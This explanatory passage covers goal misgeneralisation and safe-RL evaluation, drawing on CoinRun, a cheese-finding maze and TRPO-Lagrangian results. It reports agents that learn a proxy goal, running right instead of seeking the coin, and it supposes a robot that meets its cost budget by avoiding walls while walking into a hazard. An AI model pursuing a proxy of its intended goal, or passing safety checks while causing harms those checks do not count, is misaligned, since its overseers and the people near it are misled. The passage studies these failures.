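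When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured reaching the coin.

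A success rate can be misleading without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent managed 55.5%, so the 59% is little evidence that the agent was seeking coins. The paper attributes most of the successes to the agent running into the coin on its way to the right, and suggests that its small advantage over the baseline came from avoiding monsters and lava.

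Extra action noise would probably not have corrected the agent's goal or exposed the error. The coin would still have been at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent that runs right would still have collected it in a noise test on those levels. The levels already varied in terrain and obstacles, but that was not enough. Training had to vary the coin's position, the one feature that separated the two goals.

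Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation, and randomising it in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

The amount of randomisation needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until this region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked.

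The same thing could happen with a safety constraint. Suppose every hazard in a robot's training environments is next to a wall. PPO-Lagrangian could meet its budget by training the robot to avoid walls, and the robot would pass any noise test in those environments. In a building with a hazard in the middle of the floor, the robot might steer away from the walls and into the hazard.

### A cost that misses the harm

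In CoinRun the reward was correct, so a test with the coin in a new place could expose the error. But if the cost function leaves out a kind of harm, a policy can cause that harm in every episode and still pass. Changing the environment or adding episodes doesn't help, because the test never counts the harm.

Even when a test measures a relevant cost, it needs a suitable limit on that cost. GS and colleagues recalculated TRPO-Lagrangian's results on PointGoal for different cost budgets. Under their bounded disturbances, the upper bound on its failure rate averaged 3.3% with the test budget of 100 and 47.5% with the training budget of 25.

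On AntVelocity without noise, TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within its cost budget in all 10,000 episodes. Taken alone, that result puts the 95% upper bound on its violation rate at 0.03%. But the cost on this task measures only speeding, so the bound doesn't cover other harms, such as knocking someone over at a permitted speed.
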